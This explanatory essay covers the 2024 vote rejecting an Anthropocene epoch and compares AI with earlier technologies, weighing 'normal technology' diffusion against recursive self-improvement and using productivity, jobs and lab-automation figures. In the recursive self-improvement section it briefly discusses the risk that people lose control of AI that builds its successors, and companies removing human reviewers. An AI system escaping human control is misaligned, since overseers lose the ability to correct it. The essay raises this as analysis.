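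Plutonium makes an excellent marker because wind spread it everywhere within a year or two and traces will last for well over 100,000 years. But it did not cause most of the changes that the epoch was meant to represent. According to *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?* (Zhong, 2024), the working group chose the mid-twentieth century because economic growth, energy use and the size of cities all surged after the war. If governments had never tested a bomb, carbon dioxide would still have risen, and geologists would have needed another marker. The science magazine Eos reports that plastics or other manufactured materials might have served as well. The fallout faded after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, but energy use kept surging.

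### The vote of 2024, and what it decided

The proposal went first to a committee of specialists in the last 2.6 million years, and needed the support of 60% of them. Voting ended on 4 March 2024. The International Union of Geological Sciences' account, *The Anthropocene*, gives the result as 4 in favour, 12 against and 3 abstentions. Zhong, who broke the news a day later, reported the same votes for and against but 2 abstentions.

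The committee's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, a former leader of the working group, objected that members had had too little time for discussion. He and a vice-chair issued a press statement, posted by the environmental historian Clifford (2024), that referred to an "alleged" vote. The working group complained of procedural irregularities and, according to the Vienna Anthropocene Network's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, of a lack of scientific counter-arguments. The chairs of the 17 specialist committees then upheld the result, with 15 in favour, one abstention and one conflict of interest. The IUGS account is the winning side's version of the dispute, but even if the complaints were fair, a few more weeks of discussion would probably not have turned 4 votes into a 60% majority.

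Members had several reasons for voting no. Most geological epochs last millions of years, and this one had lasted about seventy years. Some members thought human influence began at different times in different places, so no single line could represent it. Crawford Lake itself contains pollen from maize grown by Indigenous farmers who lived beside it centuries before the first European settlers. Mike Walker, a committee member, told Zhong that ignoring such earlier influence would mean ignoring the true impact of humans on the planet.

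Walker and others prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event". In geology, an event needs no official starting date and can unfold at different speeds in different places. The term does not necessarily support gradualism, because geological events include some of the sharpest changes in the history of life. The Great Oxygenation, when microbes added oxygen to the air, took about 300 million years and permanently changed the planet. A change can therefore be slow and have no agreed beginning, yet still separate two very different periods.

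The committee decided against adding an epoch beginning around 1950 to the geological time scale, though hardly any of its members believe that people have left the planet unchanged. Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist who opposed the proposal, told Zhong that the vote was a narrow, technical matter and had nothing to do with the evidence of human impact. Both sides agree that fallout, plastic, industrial ash and rapid warming have left clear traces, especially since the middle of the twentieth century. In their joint statement confirming the result, the IUGS and ICS (2024) expected scientists and the public to go on using the word "Anthropocene".

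The vote is even less informative about technology. Sediment can show when a material became common and how quickly it spread, but not whether anyone intended this, feared it or changed their plans because of it. The plutonium in Crawford Lake comes from hundreds of tests, none of them an act of war. It is evidence that governments could build hydrogen bombs and were willing to explode them, but it doesn't explain why they never used one against each other.

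## Historical analogies for artificial intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared it to the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the atomic bomb. Barry (2026), in *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”*, compares it to Roman slavery, and tells of a senator's son who learned the alphabet with the help of 24 slave boys, each named after a letter. These comparisons lead to very different expectations, but most of them have the same form:

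1. An earlier technology had a certain feature, and a certain result followed.
2. AI has the same feature.
3. A similar result will therefore probably follow.

An analogy between AI and an earlier technology supports a prediction only if the feature they share helped to cause the earlier result and nothing about AI would prevent it. Electricity, for example, took about forty years to make factories much more productive, partly because owners had to wire and rebuild them. AI mostly avoids that delay because it runs over the internet on computers and phones that people already own. But factory owners also had to work out a better way to organise production. If that took most of the forty years, AI may well be slow to raise productivity too, since companies still have to reorganise their work around it.

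There are also very few cases to compare. Economists usually cite steam, electricity and computers, and three technologies can't show much about how a fourth will behave.

### One computer revolution, or a new one

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, doesn't think AI is a revolution of its own. In an interview, Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), Palmer says people in Silicon Valley ask whether they have lived through six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. Palmer tells them they are living through one, the computer revolution. Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI are all stages of it, just as Gutenberg's press kept having new effects through pamphlets, news networks and eventually newspapers.

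The history of printing supports the idea that one invention can keep having new effects for a very long time. Gutenberg was printing Bibles by 1455, and the first weekly newspaper appeared in Strasbourg 150 years later, in 1605. But the number of revolutions depends on how broadly one describes the technology. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer 2023) describes a single information revolution that has lasted for twenty generations and includes the press, the telegraph, radio and television, which would make the computer only one stage of it.

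Neither grouping indicates how large the next stage will be. Newspapers were a later use of the press, yet they may have changed politics more than printed Bibles did. The comparison also leaves out that AI writes text and computer programs itself, whereas a press copies what people have written. People who expect a break consider this the most important feature of AI.

Some writers count in the opposite direction. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, sees a whole constellation of technological revolutions happening at once.

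In *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, Raven points out that Palmer's view resembles that of people who follow Carlota Perez, and links to a post on AI as the end of the digital wave. Perez dates that wave, her fifth technological revolution, from 1971. Her revolutions have started 33 to 63 years apart, so the next could begin at any time between 2004 and 2034. AI could therefore be the end of the fifth revolution or the start of a sixth. The current investment boom doesn't settle which. Bubbles usually come early in a revolution, which would fit a sixth, but Perez already identifies two in the fifth.

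### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case for recurrence. They set it out in April 2025 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they call electricity normal too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology passes through several stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.
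2. Most benefits and harms arise in the later stages, when people use the technology.
3. Those stages move at the speed of people and institutions, and better AI does little to hurry them.
4. AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also played down a famous chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, which suggests that most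 early users were just curious about it.

They did accept that AI feels different to the people adopting it. In the 1990s many people waited years to buy a computer and get online, and meanwhile learned a little at work or at a friend's house. People have to decide at once whether to use AI, because they already have access to it. This is a good explanation of why people could sincerely report a sudden break while their habits changed slowly.

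Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that most people wait until a new tool is plainly useful and easy to use, and that hype mainly encourages a few to experiment. He finds the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even", though he has no doubt that the technology is useful for historical research.

The theory is hard to test, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as a description, a prediction and a recommendation. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic readers are to their view. This is fair for a claim about the later stages, but it means that no test of AI's abilities can count against the theory. They also called their central claim almost tautological. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the word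 "normal" and treats it as rhetoric. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that nothing in evolution would have pushed human forecasting to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools as well as biology, and that those tools include AI. This is true, but it weakens the forecasting prediction. If people may use ever better AI, the AI could do most of the forecasting without ever outperforming the people who use it.

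### Shorter delays, and new work for people

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund, the economist Niall Kishtainy (2025) compares AI with steam, electricity and computers. He expects AI to raise productivity sooner than any of the three did, though perhaps not as spectacularly as enthusiasts hope. He reasons that societies have become better at using new technologies. Electricity raised productivity sooner than steam did, and computers did so sooner still. If this pattern continues, the history usually cited to predict a long delay also suggests that the delay for AI will be shorter than the earlier ones.

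He is less sure about wages. He uses a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation has two opposing effects:

- Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers labour's share of national income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.
- New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, such as the work of the first telephone operators. They call this the reinstatement effect.

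Kishtainy thinks the displacement of workers by machines was stronger in the early Industrial Revolution, and their reinstatement in new tasks was stronger for much of the twentieth century. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether people will do the new tasks this time. After earlier inventions, people did them because machines could not. If AI can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, reinstatement may not happen, even if it happened regularly before.

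### Analogies with known endings

People may also choose an analogy because of how the story ends. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues this in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026):

1. People who are uncertain about the present look to history for a similar case.
2. They tend to pick cases that ended bearably. Fascism lost, and governments managed the nuclear arms race.
3. The comparison then suggests, usually without anyone saying so, that the present will end bearably too.
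4. As a result, people underestimate how dangerous and how new their situation is.

There is good reason to expect the bias in the second step, because analogies can come only from dangers that people survived. No nuclear war has ended civilisation, and if one had, hardly anyone would be left to cite it. But many analogies are not at all consoling, including Barry's comparison with slavery and the one with horses, which never regained the work they lost.

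Comparisons can also serve as excuses. In the *Asterisk* interview, the novelist Ken Liu suggests that people who want to make large changes like to present themselves as agents of history, because nobody can blame them for something inevitable. Palmer agrees that if only great forces make history, no one has a choice. A wish to avoid blame is a reason to check an analogy carefully, but it doesn't make the analogy false.

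Tooze compares AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and argues that the two differ in their political economy. The American government paid for the bomb, whereas private investors are paying for AI, partly with borrowed money. Cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping AI might well do so. He describes today's dangerous technologies as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

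This is a strong objection to the bomb analogy, but it makes the railway analogy more attractive. Private investors also paid for the British railway mania of the 1840s, and a ban on new lines in 1846 would have ruined many of them. Tooze allows for this when he says that people may be in a new mixture of old stories. It is hard to name an earlier technology that combined the finances of a railway boom with a danger comparable to the bomb's. Neither analogy can establish whether AI is that dangerous, however, because that depends on AI itself.

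### Machines that do the research

The main argument for a break concerns who does the inventing. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the current debate back to this passage. "Recursive self-improvement" now usually means AI that builds its own successors. The argument can be set out like this:

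1. Earlier machines sped up production, but people still did the inventing.
2. The number of human researchers grows slowly, because people take decades to raise and educate.
3. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.
4. If these copies improve AI, each generation will speed up the next, and the past speed of invention will be a poor guide.

In Kremer's theory, growth stopped accelerating when richer parents began to have fewer children, but companies that earn more from AI can buy more computers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls AI that could do this work "a major development in the history of technology" and warns that people might lose control of it.

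The fourth step is the most doubtful. Suppose that a share h of the time research takes is work that AI can't speed up, such as a human decision or a slow experiment, and that AI does everything else k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

If h is a half, research can go at most twice as fast, however large k becomes. If h is a tenth, the limit is ten times. The limit disappears only when h falls to zero, so the last few human tasks matter far more than the first ones AI takes over. Extra AI researchers may also hinder one another. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more computers and more agents bring more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

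Narayanan gives a reason why h may stay above zero. In a September 2026 reply to a chart of how much of its research Anthropic had automated, he predicted that companies will automate any task they understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He also thinks people should keep this role because it lets them stay in control, so his forecast is partly a policy recommendation. A company in a race might decide that its human reviewers are the slowest part of the process and remove them.

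The two sides are closer than they were in 2025. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They still think things outside the AI would limit the effects. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists many of these limits, including court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition.

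Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested whether economies were approaching unlimited growth and found that they were far from passing most of the tests. Nordhaus published the results in 2021, before the current AI systems existed, so they don't show where economies are heading.

### Whether AI would be a second break

The rupture reading of the past holds that there was only one break, the Industrial Revolution. That conflicts with expecting AI to be another break of the same size, since the Industrial Revolution would then not be unique. Oded Galor, an economist who has spent much of his career on the escape from Malthusian stagnation, seems willing to accept more than one break. Galor (2026) is titled *The Third Great Transition: From Human-Bound to Autonomous AI-Driven Innovation*.

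The views of Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, are more consistent with a single break. He has compared the Industrial Revolution to the development of language, but he describes AI as one invention among many. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2026), he said that AI investment was something of a speculative bubble, and "that is not abnormal". He sees no evidence that people will ever run out of ideas. Asked whether AI only repeats what people already know, he said that much innovation recombines existing ideas, which is easier when knowledge is accessible.

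Mokyr worries more about institutions than about AI. He fears for tolerance of heretical ideas, competition between firms, and the public bodies that establish facts. *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that he also said AI was getting too much attention and that technologies to reverse ageing would eventually matter more to the economy.

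Mokyr's position makes sense if invention became self-sustaining around 1800 and every later technology is a product of that change. It would fail if AI took over inventing, because that would alter the process he thinks began then.

### What each side predicts, and the figures for 2026

The two sides make these predictions:

| Measure | If people and institutions set the pace | If AI research sets the pace |
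|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | May improve quickly | Improve faster and faster |
| Use at work | Spreads over years or decades | Slow at first, then possibly sudden |
| National productivity | Rises gradually after a delay | Barely changes at first, then grows much faster than ever before |
| Jobs | Some shrink while new ones appear | Eventually few tasks remain that people do better |
| Speed of AI research | Limited by the people involved | Each generation of AI speeds up the next |

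The first four rows differ little in the early years, so most of the figures for 2026 suit both sides.

AI's abilities have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model, so the earlier score was no longer good evidence that AI could not do whole jobs. But Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for progress this fast, and the index doesn't measure how many clients now give such projects to AI.

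More than a billion people use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Adoption has been very fast, but the number of users does not measure how much work they do with AI. According to slides Narayanan presented in 2025, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides give the resulting productivity gain as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which matches a 25% increase in productivity during those hours. Spread over three years, even the higher figure is only about 0.3 points a year. These estimates are now old, and the share of working hours has probably risen since.

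A gain that small would be hard to see in the national figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, found that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years and about the average since the late 1940s. Productivity grew by about 3.2% a year between 1947 and the mid-1960s, so AI has not yet produced growth unprecedented in living memory. This is evidence against predictions of a boom by 2026, but not against the argument about self-improving research, which puts the acceleration later. Defenders of slow diffusion expected this result.

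The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment there. These results could be the start of a general replacement of workers, or an ordinary displacement effect that new jobs will later offset. The case of the hand-loom weavers shows that early employment figures can mislead in either direction.

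Liu offers a gradualist explanation for some of the job losses. He says that companies spent decades turning customer service from a respected occupation into scripted work, which a language model could then easily take over. If he is right, the changes that led to these losses began long before AI.

Software engineering is a harder test for the view that AI will suddenly replace workers, because AI is very good at it and few regulations protect engineers. In a 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence already rules out the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches a certain level of ability. Narayanan notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. This is good evidence about AI that can write code but still needs direction, though it is weaker evidence about AI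 that needs none.

### Has AI research sped up?

The two sides differ most on the last row of the table, and the evidence conflicts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with code. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast, so AI sped it up by about two thirds. METR called its estimate very uncertain. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

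In the September 2026 post that Narayanan was answering, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude had done that share of the work instantly and had not helped with the rest, research would have gone about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). It presumably did help with the rest, so the two estimates need not conflict. The increase over six months is more striking than the 26% itself, though Narayanan noted that the chart still showed 0% at the highest level of automation.

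In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR analysed a different series, OpenAI's published measurements of how badly its models predicted unseen portions of its own code after pretraining alone. METR calculated that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual rules would suggest a slowdown. This looks like a structural break and is the best evidence so far for acceleration, but it covers only one company, one kind of text and less than a year of faster progress. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research and how much from people or extra computing power.

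Google DeepMind saw no such break. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI's abilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model exceeded the trend, the laboratory attributed this to extra computing power and investment. But in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

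Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps to build its successors, which is much less than building them alone. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need increasing help from AI just to keep a steady pace. The pace of progress would then not show how large AI's contribution was, much as a steady national growth rate can fail to show the rise of one region.

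Dated predictions may separate the two sides better than these figures. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. A debate he hosted a few days later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), produced a wider range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects AI-controlled robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, which would weaken Kishtainy's argument that physical work will hold AI back.

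When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much the same. Although this seems flatly opposed to Kokotajlo's forecast, both sides could say that events had gone as they expected if a laboratory built a superintelligence late in 2027 and hardly anyone had used it by the end of the year.
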